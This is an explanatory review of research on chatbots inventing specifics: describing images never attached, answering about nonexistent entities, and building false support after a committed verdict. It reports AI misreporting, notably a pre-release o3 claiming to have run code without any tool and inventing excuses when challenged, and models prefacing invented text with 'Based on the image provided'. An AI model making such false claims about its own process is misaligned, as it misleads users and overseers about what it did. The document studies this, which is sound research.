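Published cases rarely show whether a chatbot invented a false detail or repeated one it had found. An experiment can rule out most of the sources it might have repeated. Researchers can ask about a photograph without attaching one, or about a conference that never took place, so that the model has no image to describe and no facts to recall. With web search off, any name, number or place in the answer must come from the wording of the question and the continuations that training has made likely after such wording. Researchers also don't need an answer key, because any description of a missing photograph is wrong.

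### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite views. They sent each question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", to the models as text only, with no hint that anything was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The researchers counted a response that did neither as a "mirage", a confident description of an image that does not exist.

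The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then added a type of instruction common in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data". With this instruction, most of the models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time, even though it might have made the lack of such evidence more apparent.

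The answers contained many specifics. Gemini 3 Pro read a licence plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. It attributed a painting to Giotto, named the fresco and dated it to about 1305, and it identified Lake Nicaragua in a satellite image. Giotto's fresco and Lake Nicaragua exist, so these are misattached specifics, like Freek Vonk's name in the anaconda reply. The crowd is fabricated. Asadi and colleagues also report that models prefaced invented text with phrases such as "Based on the image provided", which is a false process claim.

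Different models answered the same question with different details. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a microscope slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. One configuration of Gemini 3 Pro took a newspaper to be Spanish and named *El País* among the mastheads, and another took it to be Chinese and quoted phrases from it. If the models had been recalling one famous picture, their answers should have agreed more. Each answer instead describes a typical example of whatever the question mentions.

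The 60 per cent figure counts each answer once, whether it is a bare plant name or a full radiology report, so Phantom-0 shows that models invent specifics but not how many per answer.

Asadi and colleagues used the companies' APIs. When Full Fact did the same, OpenAI and Google considered the method unrepresentative. The criticism is partly right, since the researchers found that the companies' ordinary chat interfaces acknowledged a missing image more often. But when they put "Number of attachments: 1" before the question, the chat interfaces produced mirages at rates similar to the APIs'. A failed upload could put a model in much the same position, as could a link supplied instead of an image, which OpenAI says happened in Full Fact's audit.

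### Newer models

Asadi and colleagues tested models from 2025. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers many of those models' successors. Its benchmark, or standard set of test questions, has 1,116 items about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images. The researchers removed the images and gave the questions to 28 models. The models pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer in only 9.2 per cent of the 31,248 responses.

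The models varied widely around the average. Grok 4.7 withheld an answer for this reason 51.2 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so 48.0 per cent of the time, up from 15.0 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most accurate of the 28 models when it had the images, did so in 0.8 per cent of its responses, no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1.3 per cent. The rate was 3.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5.

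Not all of the other 90.8 per cent of responses are mirages. The prompt asked for an answer, and the researchers counted a guess as an answer even if the model added that it couldn't see the image. Some questions contain enough text for an educated guess. Refusals for other reasons don't count as acknowledgments either, which matters most for the Claude models because their safety filters block some of the biology questions. The figures are best read as how often models decline because the image is missing, and only some companies' newer models do better on that measure.

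Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that when a mathematics problem is missing crucial visual information, reasoning models recheck the image and their own argument more, but still have limited ability to abstain.

### A lean toward disease

If invented details come from expectations, some should appear more often than others, because some pictures are more common. Asadi and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a nonexistent image of "my" skin mole, electrocardiogram, brain MRI, chest X-ray or pathology slide. They asked each question 200 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which of the likely words the software picks.

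"Normal" and the category for responses without a diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases taken together were much more common than either. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

The prompt may have contributed to this lean. It stated there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", and people who ask for a diagnosis are usually worried about something. The test does not show how much of the lean would remain with a more neutral question.

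Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation for the content of such answers. Training examples pair questions with the right images, so training never determines what a model should do when the image is absent. Suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over all the images that might have come with the question:

*p*(answer | question, no image) = Σ *p*(answer | question, image) × *p*(image | question)

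The sum runs over possible images, weighted by how likely each is given the question. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the answer will be close to the answer the model would give if it had that image. Images usually enter training data because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely picture of a mole is a worrying one.

Ahmed and colleagues did not observe the averaging inside a model. It is an assumption, but it fits the medical results and the Columbia Journalism Review's suggestion about why models mistook Pope Leo for Francis. Yemen might be a similar default for photographs of starving children, but nobody outside xAI can check this, because it would require counting such photographs in Grok's training data.

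### Guessing and assuming

Models can answer a question correctly while describing an image they never received. Asadi and colleagues gave four models questions from six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. On MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of university subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 76 per cent with images and about 48 per cent without, while random choice among four options would give 25 per cent. Models often supported these correct answers by describing features of the missing image.

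The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than ten per cent on average. Its explanations were comparable to the reference explanations, and some were indistinguishable from them. A fluent description of an X-ray is therefore no evidence that the image was processed.

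GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when the researchers told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues infer that there are two modes of operation. In "guess mode" the model reasons cautiously from the question. In "mirage mode" it behaves as though it had an image, which somehow gives it access to patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't otherwise use. The accuracy figures are compatible with this, but they come from one model. In the new instruction, the researchers also invited the model to guess and asked for a justification, as well as revealing that the image was missing, and either of those additions could change the answers.

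In the researchers' examples, GPT-5.1 stopped describing pictures once it was told there were none, and reasoned from the wording of the question instead. They don't report how often this happened. If it is typical, telling the model that there is no image prevents many of the invented specifics, and the trigger is the question's unstated assumption that a picture exists.

### Is a mirage a kind of hallucination?

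Asadi and colleagues argue that mirages differ from hallucinations. They say a hallucinating model adds ungrounded details within a valid "epistemic frame", for example by making up a citation in an essay that someone asked for. In a mirage, the frame itself is false because the model proceeds as if it had received something it never did. They add that a mirage need not contain a wrong answer.

This distinction is useful for building and testing these systems. The benchmark results show that accuracy scores can't reveal a mirage. The first remedy for a mirage is to check whether the image arrived, which wouldn't prevent a made-up citation.

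The evidence that mirages differ in kind from ordinary hallucinations is weaker. The definition of a mirage depends on what the user supplied, not on what happened inside the model. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the internal mechanism and that their account of it is an inference. Their comparison of guessing with assuming doesn't settle the question, because neither condition includes an image that the model could hallucinate about in the ordinary way.

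The boundary is also hard to draw. Questions about a missing picture or a conference that never took place contain a false premise. The anaconda clip was real, but Grok replied that Vonk had filmed it on an expedition that never happened. It's unclear whether the expedition is a false detail within a valid frame or a false frame. In either case, Vonk's name is a confabulated specific, as is the number on the Texas licence plate.

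### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model might also ignore an image it has been given. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in two models whose internal calculations anyone can inspect, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct.

When an image is present, nobody can tell from an answer alone whether it is a mirage, so the researchers first asked each question with and without its image and compared the responses. They labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer without the image in much the same words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, replied that it couldn't answer or was unsure because the image was missing. They set aside the cases in between.

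This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it will mislabel some answers. A model that answers "normal" when the chest X-ray is missing will give the same answer when shown a normal X-ray, even if it used the image.

The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the label from the numbers a model computes at each layer. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic or style, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. They then matched pairs of phrasings about the same image in which one led to a mirage-like response and the other did not.

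Simple probes trained on such pairs were right 57 to 75 per cent of the time when they used the main stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer, compared with 50 per cent for chance. A classifier that had only the words of the responses scored between 45 and 67 per cent. It did worse than the corresponding probe except on one medical benchmark for which Ovis had supplied just 18 training examples, where the two performed about equally well. The models' internal numbers therefore seem to carry a little information about mirages that is missing from the wording.

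Another type of probe used the difference between a model's internal numbers with and without the image, and reached 97 per cent on one benchmark. But the labels depend on how much the response changed when the researchers removed the image, so this probe may partly be recovering the rule that produced the labels.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. In the first, "textual biases", the model answers from the question's wording alone. In the second, "spurious images", it forms an internal representation of something that isn't there and answers as if it had seen it. Their main evidence for the second is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about radiology images. GPT-5-mini classified 2,909 of the 2,969 mirage-like examples there as needing the image, compared with about half of those in the other medical benchmark. The wording of VQA-RAD's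 questions also lowered Ovis's confidence in the correct answer, whereas the wording of the other benchmarks' questions raised it. The researchers reason that if the text helps so little, the answers must come from spurious images.

Two of their results make this less convincing. When they trained probes only on the questions from the other two benchmarks that seemed to require an image, the probes did no better. They also detected no sign of mirages in the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes pictures. A "spurious image" may therefore be only an expectation about what radiology images usually show, rather than anything visual.

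The researchers describe the split as a hypothesis, "not a causal claim". They have not tested it, which would require changing the supposed false image inside a model and checking whether the answer changes too.

### Terms and events that do not exist

Other researchers have tested recall instead of perception by asking models about made-up things. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 terms and named entities that, as far as they could establish, do not exist. They made the terms by merging parts of real words and replacing half the words in real expressions, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made the entities, mostly events, by joining common patterns to rarer words, as in "Battle for Wagner" and "Octave of Florian".

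They then searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates because the exact words appeared there. A name can exist without appearing in Dolma, so they checked 2,260 of the remaining names with a model that had access to Google Search, which flagged 4.6 per cent as real. Leaving out the flagged names barely changed the results.

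The questions asked whether the thing exists, what it is, or when or where it happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer abstained, for instance by expressing doubt or asking for context. The table gives the percentage of answers that treated an invented entity as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
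| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The last two columns are the most relevant to invented specifics. A model can explain what "Battle for Wagner" might mean by interpreting the words, but it can't answer "when" or "where" without supplying a date or a place.

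GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, accepted fewer than 5 per cent of the invented entities as real when asked whether they existed, but 80 per cent when asked where they were. Ignorance can't explain this difference, because the model had the same information about the names in both cases. Whatever allows a model to recognise a name as unfamiliar has much less influence on the answer when the question assumes the thing exists.

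Newer models were not always better here either. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash in every column. Llama's excellent scores are partly due to general caution, since it also abstained more often than most models on well-known real things.

Jung and Gonen closely read 64 answers in which models abstained on the main question, and found false or made-up information in 11 of them. For example, Mistral 7B replied that the "Delta Air train crash" was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017, which the researchers mark as invented too. The reply correctly cast doubt on the premise but added a confabulated specific, much as chatbots in Full Fact's audit debunked a claim and then added a false one.

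These models had no web access. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often abstain correctly on the same names, probably because the search finds nothing. Search would help with questions about a made-up festival, but less with questions that falsely assume a real biologist filmed a snake.

### An audit of a model on people's devices

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the small language model that Apple installs on its devices and lets developers build into their apps. The model received 110 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a property of something that doesn't exist. It answered 69.1 per cent of them as if the premise were true, and declined to answer or challenged the premise in the rest.

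How often a model abstains on false premises could reflect a general tendency to answer or to be cautious, so the researchers added 150 ordinary questions that do have answers. The model refused only 0.7 per cent of these, which shows that its abstentions on the false premises were not indiscriminate. It detected some false premises but missed most.

Three other small models did much better, with rates from 7.3 to 26.4 per cent, though they ran on remote servers rather than on a device. The grading used a fixed list of phrases that signal a refusal or a challenge, so an unusually worded objection could have been counted as an invented answer.

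Pandey and colleagues then asked the Apple model each question five times and withheld the answer if the responses differed too much. On a subset of 76 false-premise questions, this cut the rate of confident invented answers from 75.0 to 2.6 per cent. Most of the inventions must therefore have changed from one attempt to the next, which makes them arbitrary in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. If the model had learned a specific falsehood about each nonexistent thing, it would have repeated that falsehood.

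Some invented support is repeated across answers, so a check for disagreement could easily miss it. Grok, for example, repeatedly misidentified photographs from Gaza as being from Yemen. Even in the audit, about 17 per cent of the factual answers that passed the check were wrong.

### When there is a picture

A fake photograph differs from a missing one because it gives the model real visual input, and a good fake of a burning airport does show a burning airport. In the closest experiments, researchers attach a picture that doesn't fit the question.

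Ahmed and colleagues gave models 1,000 questions, each with four different inputs: the correct image, a black image, a genuine image of the same general type, and an image of an unrelated type. Before any extra training, the ten models answered as though the unsuitable images supported the question in 45 to 88 per cent of cases. An earlier study, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026), found rates of 57 to 75 per cent across 14 models.

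For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the lowest rate in the newer study, the rate was 74 per cent with black images, 38 per cent with wrong images of the right type and 24 per cent with unrelated images. So a real picture constrains the answer, but less when it resembles the kind of picture the question calls for. Larger versions of the model had lower rates, and the largest had an overall rate of 28 per cent.

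These rates are probably too high. When people checked a sample, only about 60 per cent of the answers the automated judge had labelled mirages were mirages. For a judge similar to the one Asadi and colleagues used, the figure was 48 per cent, partly because this judge is given no information about which image the model received, so it also counts accurate descriptions of a wrong picture. Phantom-0 had no pictures, so this problem should affect its rates less.

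The same researchers showed that training strongly affects the behaviour. Further training only on questions with correct images raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45 to 96 per cent. Adding black and mismatched images, with refusal as the right answer, lowered it to 6 per cent. But the model then also declined to answer 22 per cent of questions with suitable images, up from 2 per cent.

None of these experiments used fakes, and nearly all of their questions concern what a picture shows. The details that chatbots invented about news images often concerned who filmed a clip, when, or which outlet published it. A picture rarely contains that information, whether it is genuine or fake. A model with the anaconda video can hardly name the person who filmed it any more reliably than a model with no video, although the video makes some names more likely than others. The missing-image results are therefore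 more relevant to provenance than they might seem. However, they can't show how often a model volunteers a name when a user asks only whether an image is real.

Some invented details also depend on an image. Grok got "Sora News" from a logo and Venice from a shirt, and a model without an image would have had neither clue.

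## Experiments on defending an answer already chosen

A question about a missing X-ray contains a false premise, and the model's description of a fracture follows from it. A model can also supply such a premise itself. If it begins an answer with a verdict such as "Yes, this video is genuine", those words become input for the rest of the answer, and the model may then invent details to fit them, such as who filmed the video. To test this hypothesis, researchers have to check whether a model gives false details that it would not give without the verdict.

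### A yes or no in the first word

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test. The researchers gave 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Five hundred asked whether a number was prime, 500 whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain university, and 500 whether a list of one-way flights connected two cities. All the numbers were prime, and the right answer to all the other questions was no. To defend a wrong answer, a model would therefore have to name a factor, a senator or a flight, which the researchers could check.

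GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both answered "Yes" or "No" in the first token more than 95 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was wrong on 1,251 questions and GPT-3.5 on 902, and both gave a justification for every wrong answer.

When the researchers asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 replied that it is not, because 13 × 745 = 9,677. But 13 × 745 is 9,685. The product has to end in 5, because 3 × 5 is 15, so it could not be 9,677. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

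A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but checking whether a number is prime usually means trying many possible factors in turn. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that models of this type cannot do this within a single token, at least for large enough numbers. GPT-4's "No" was therefore probably little better than a guess. After "No, 9,677 is not a prime number", the obvious continuation is a factorisation, but 9,677 is prime, so any factorisation into smaller numbers would be false.

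Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claims and asked the same model about them in a new session. GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent of its own claims and GPT-3.5 rejected 67 per cent, averaged over the three sets of questions. They call the rejected claims snowballed hallucinations. The models repeated the remaining claims, which looks more like an ordinary lack of knowledge. For example, GPT-4 falsely wrote that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. In the new session, it confirmed the claim and added that he had graduated in 1917.

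The prime number results are weaker evidence than they look. Every factor the models proposed was wrong, so "No" was always the correct reply to the follow-up question. A model that tends to answer "No" would therefore seem to recognise its mistakes without doing any arithmetic. GPT-4 had already answered "No" for 374 of the 500 primes.

The senator questions don't have this problem to the same degree, because the follow-up questions covered both the state and the university. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. In the new session, it confirmed the state but rejected the university. Its original answer had included the correct college, Bowdoin, but then added that Hale "later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School". The law school is a misattached specific that makes an otherwise correct biography fit the answer "Yes".

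### Reasoning before answering

If models err because they answer too early, they should do better when they reason first. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, and wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58 for GPT-4 and from 902 to 141 for GPT-3.5. Both models got every senator question right. Choosing tokens more randomly had almost no effect.

In 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, it still supported its answer with claims that it rejected when asked about them separately. A model can commit to a false statement partway through its reasoning as well as in its first word. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 wrote that three flights left city E, although there were only two, and then included the nonexistent third flight in its route. The models also sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps.

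A wrong answer to these questions can't be supported truthfully, because a prime number can't be factorised into smaller numbers. But a wrong answer about a picture can be supported with true statements, as when Grok wrongly judged the video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv to be real and cited factual news reports. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong verdict can lead to invented support, but its percentages don't apply to questions about pictures.

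### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Written reasoning helps only if the model has not already settled on an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early answers inside five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The models answered four types of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some clues, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

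Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". For 500 questions per task, the researchers recorded the numbers that the model had computed by the final colon, before it wrote any reasoning. They averaged these numbers separately for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no", then subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. This gave a direction pointing from "no" to "yes". They then measured how closely the model's numbers for 500 new questions lined up with that direction.

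The predictions' score was the probability that a question the model later answered "yes" would rank above one it answered "no". A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lower for the logic puzzles, at 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning improved accuracy most on those puzzles, so the models seem to work out more of these answers as they write.

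Cox and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, this changed no more than a fifth of the answers. But when the researchers inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, the models switched answers on 52 to 78 per cent of the anachronism questions.

### Forcing a different answer

An early answer might be readable without influencing what follows. To test for influence, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed the model towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of the yes-no direction to its internal numbers at every token it wrote. This technique, called steering, often flipped the answer. Pushing equally hard in a random direction flipped fewer answers, especially in the larger models.

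One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and answered correctly. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

GPT-5-mini then judged the reasoning behind the flipped answers. It decided whether any premise was false and whether the conclusion followed from the premises, which gives four categories:

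| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | *Sound reasoning.* Should not occur, since the answer is wrong | *Non-entailment.* Limes are the cheapest fruit, so "Limes is the cheapest" is implausible |
| **At least one premise false** | *Confabulation.* Messi is a basketball player, so the sentence is plausible | *Hallucination.* The model misreads which birds the clues describe, then draws a conclusion that they do not support |

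Cox and colleagues use these names for whole arguments, but a single false premise can be a confabulated specific in either cell of the bottom row.

The researchers ran GPT-5-mini a second time on a random sample of 200 arguments to check its consistency. In the first run, it had classified 108 of them as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, and had mistakenly judged five to be sound. Fewer than a quarter of the flipped answers in the sample had coherent false support like the Messi sentence. In a fifth, the argument stated only true premises and still gave the wrong answer, so a forced verdict evidently doesn't always lead to invented support.

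GPT-5-mini gave the same label in both runs for only 81.5 per cent of the arguments, so these proportions are approximate. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no".

It's also unclear whether the model in the Messi example settled on its answer before writing the false sentence about basketball. Steering towards "plausible" might have caused that sentence, and the answer might then have followed from it. Cox and colleagues argue against this explanation by citing the non-entailment cases, in which the answer changed although the written reasoning did not support it. Those cases show that steering can bypass the written reasoning, but not that it did so in the Messi example.

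The researchers tested one model trained to reason at length, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance, except on the anachronism questions, and steering changed barely more of them than a random push did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning. If so, the results apply better to a chatbot that answers immediately than to one that reasons first.

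### One false claim after another

A reply about a video often contains several details, and a false one can become the basis for the next. Chakrabarti (2026) measured this in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, using longer texts on general topics written by Qwen3 models. Claude split each text into factual claims and searched the web for support for each. The table shows how often a claim was unsupported, depending on the claim just before it.

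| Model size (parameters) | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The table covers only texts that contain both supported and unsupported claims. A model that knows nothing about a topic will get nearly everything wrong, and including texts from such cases would raise the ratios to between 1.28 and 2.85.

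The table shows that bigger models make fewer unsupported claims, whether the preceding claim was supported or not, although Chakrabarti describes them as less reliable. The ratio between the two error rates rises largely because errors after a supported claim become rarer. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, a preceding error raises the error rate by about 20 percentage points at every size.

The table doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Neighbouring claims are often about the same thing, so a model that knows little about a politician's childhood may get both the school and the year wrong. Chakrabarti also found that unsupported claims become more common towards the end of a text, which would place them near each other even if none influenced another.

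### Interrupting the sequence

To look for a causal effect, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing. A larger model from the same family read the same text and calculated its own probabilities for the next token. For each possible token, let δ be the logarithm of the smaller model's probability minus the logarithm of the larger model's. If δ is positive, the smaller model rates the token more highly than the larger one does. Averaged over the tokens that the smaller model might pick,

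average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

This is true of any quantity that varies. Chakrabarti calls the first term on the right squared bias and the second one risk. Suppose the smaller model gives two dates a probability of 50 per cent each, while the larger model gives them 80 and 20 per cent. Then δ is −0.47 for one date and 0.92 for the other. The average is 0.22, so the squared bias is only 0.05, but the variance is 0.48, so almost all of the disagreement is risk. One date is a much worse choice than the other under the larger model's probabilities, but this can't be detected from the smaller model's probabilities alone.

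The intervention reduced the variance and left the average unchanged. It started whenever the larger model strongly favoured a token that the smaller model underrated. For two tokens, it then made tokens less likely the further their δ was from the average in either direction. This also made some tokens that the larger model preferred less likely, so the intervention did not simply copy the larger model's choices.

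This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the text by 35 to 74 per cent in six models from three families. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share fell from 34.6 to 12.8 per cent. Chakrabarti also tried increasing the variance, but this did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which makes it less likely that the benefit came merely from disturbing the text.

These reductions are best read as an upper limit. The method needs a stronger model running alongside, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The Qwen3 and OLMo results come from only 20 to 23 texts per model. The intervention also acted on an average of 16 to 48 tokens per text, so it may have prevented many errors unrelated to earlier ones.

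A narrower version acted only between two consecutive unsupported claims and prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second ones. Chakrabarti had selected pairs in which the second claim was unsupported, so almost any change to the words in between would have replaced some of those claims with true ones by chance. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of the first error. As the table above shows, the 8-billion-parameter model follows an unsupported claim with a supported one half the time without the intervention, yet the intervention prevented only 33 to 39 per cent of its second errors.

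### Why uncertainty is a weaker warning after the first error

Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, and disagreement suggests that the model is inventing an answer arbitrarily. Chakrabarti applied a version of this measure to single claims and found that it was 28 to 34 per cent lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that started a run. A detector based on this measure would therefore respond less to the later errors, which were almost four times as numerous as the first ones.

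Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps at the start of the first false claim and that this increase halves in less than one token, while the disagreement with the larger model takes about three to five tokens to halve. In Grok's reply about the anaconda, several surnames might have followed "recorded by Professor". Once the reply contained Freek Vonk's name, a scientific expedition was an easy continuation, and a detector that uses only the model's own probabilities might not flag it.

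Part of the drop may simply come from how the claims were scored. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 other texts the model had written from the same prompt, and recorded whether each text supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. A detail that builds on an earlier invention may appear in none of the other texts, so all 25 would neither support nor contradict it. The method counts that result as complete agreement, so a detail could score low because it appears in only one text, not because the model would give it every time.

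### Conversations about a picture

In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how errors spread over a conversation about an image. They wrote 4,992 six-turn dialogues about unedited images and used 2,000 for testing. The first two questions ask what the picture shows. The third contains a false premise, for example by asking why an animal that isn't in the picture is running. The fourth refers back to the imaginary thing with a word such as "it", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion based on that thing. The last tells the model to look closely at the image again. GPT-5 graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 11 models.

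| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3: false premise | Turn 4: "it" | Turn 5: conclusion | Turn 6: look again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60 | 57 | 27 | 9 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 51 | 24 | 11 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 61 | 59 | 65 | 76 |
| Seed-1.6 | 66 | 69 | 64 | 63 | 78 |

Jiang and colleagues infer from the recovery in the last turn that the models still have the visual information, but that the text of the conversation increasingly outweighs it. All these models did recover, though the last question differs from the one before and may be easier. Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 hardly declined, so the collapse isn't inevitable. But even Seed-1.6, the best of the 11, got turns 3, 4 and 5 all right in only 42 per cent of the dialogues.

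The benchmark does not isolate the effect of a model's commitment to its own earlier answers. In at least 30 per cent of the dialogues, Qwen3-VL-32B was right at turn 3 and wrong at turn 4, so at turn 4 it cannot have been defending a false premise it had accepted at turn 3. The later questions also assume that the imaginary object exists, so the errors could come from the user's wording as well as from the model's earlier answers.

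### Actions that o3 never took

A model can defend a false account of its own actions too. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the AI research lab Transluce, describes an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code but repeatedly claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it gave a supposed prime number and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In another, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

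These are process claims, like Copilot's invented image searches, and when users questioned them, o3 defended them by inventing more. That looks like commitment, but Transluce points to another possible factor, which is that OpenAI's reasoning models lose access to their written reasoning from earlier turns. A model asked how it reached an answer may therefore have no record to consult. Unless it admits this, it has to make up an account, even if it has no tendency to defend what it wrote before.

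### People who explain choices they did not make

Psychologists have observed something similar in healthy people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and asked the participant to explain the choice.

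The participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including the swaps they mentioned only in interviews afterwards, the total was at most 26 per cent. Lead researcher Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews confirmed the effect was real and participants had not simply been afraid to speak up. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

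Three raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped compared the explanations. They found those for swapped photographs to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Other explanations fitted the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph the participant was now holding.

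The comparison with language models is closest for claims about how an answer was reached. The woman in the swapped photograph did have dark hair, and only the claim that this was the reason for choosing her was false, whereas GPT-4's factorisation of 9,677 was false about the number itself. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusions about the mechanism, so the resemblance is no evidence that people and models produce these explanations in the same way. The resemblance does show that a detailed and confident explanation is weak evidence of how anyone reached a decision, even when the speaker is sincere.

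### Invented support behind a correct verdict

Commitment to an earlier answer is a good explanation for a supporting claim that the model rejects when it hasn't already given that answer. It explains why GPT-4 gave a factorisation, but not why it gave 13 × 745 in particular. It might also explain why Grok credited someone with filming the anaconda, but not why it named Freek Vonk.

Defending an error can't explain the details that chatbots invent after a correct verdict, such as the false quotation Grok added to its correct answer about Zohran Mamdani. Commitment might still play a part if the model is committed to explaining its verdict, whether right or wrong. Every authentic press photograph has a photographer, so a model that correctly answers "real" may then name one even if it has no information about who took the picture.

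The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Cox and colleagues don't show how often models invent specifics to defend an answer they have already chosen. Zhang and colleagues tested the models' supporting claims only when the verdict was wrong, and Cox and colleagues classified only the answers that steering had made wrong. Models also invent specifics when they have no earlier answer to defend, as they did when Asadi and colleagues asked about a fracture in a missing X-ray. In such cases, other causes, such as training that rewards guessing, are more plausible.

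Researchers could measure how the verdict affects invented specifics by writing the first words of the model's answer themselves. They would show the model the same authentic and fake pictures three times, starting its answer with "Yes, it is real", "No, it is AI-generated" or a neutral phrase, and count the invented specifics that follow. If invented specifics were as common after correct verdicts as after wrong ones, defending an error could not be their main cause.

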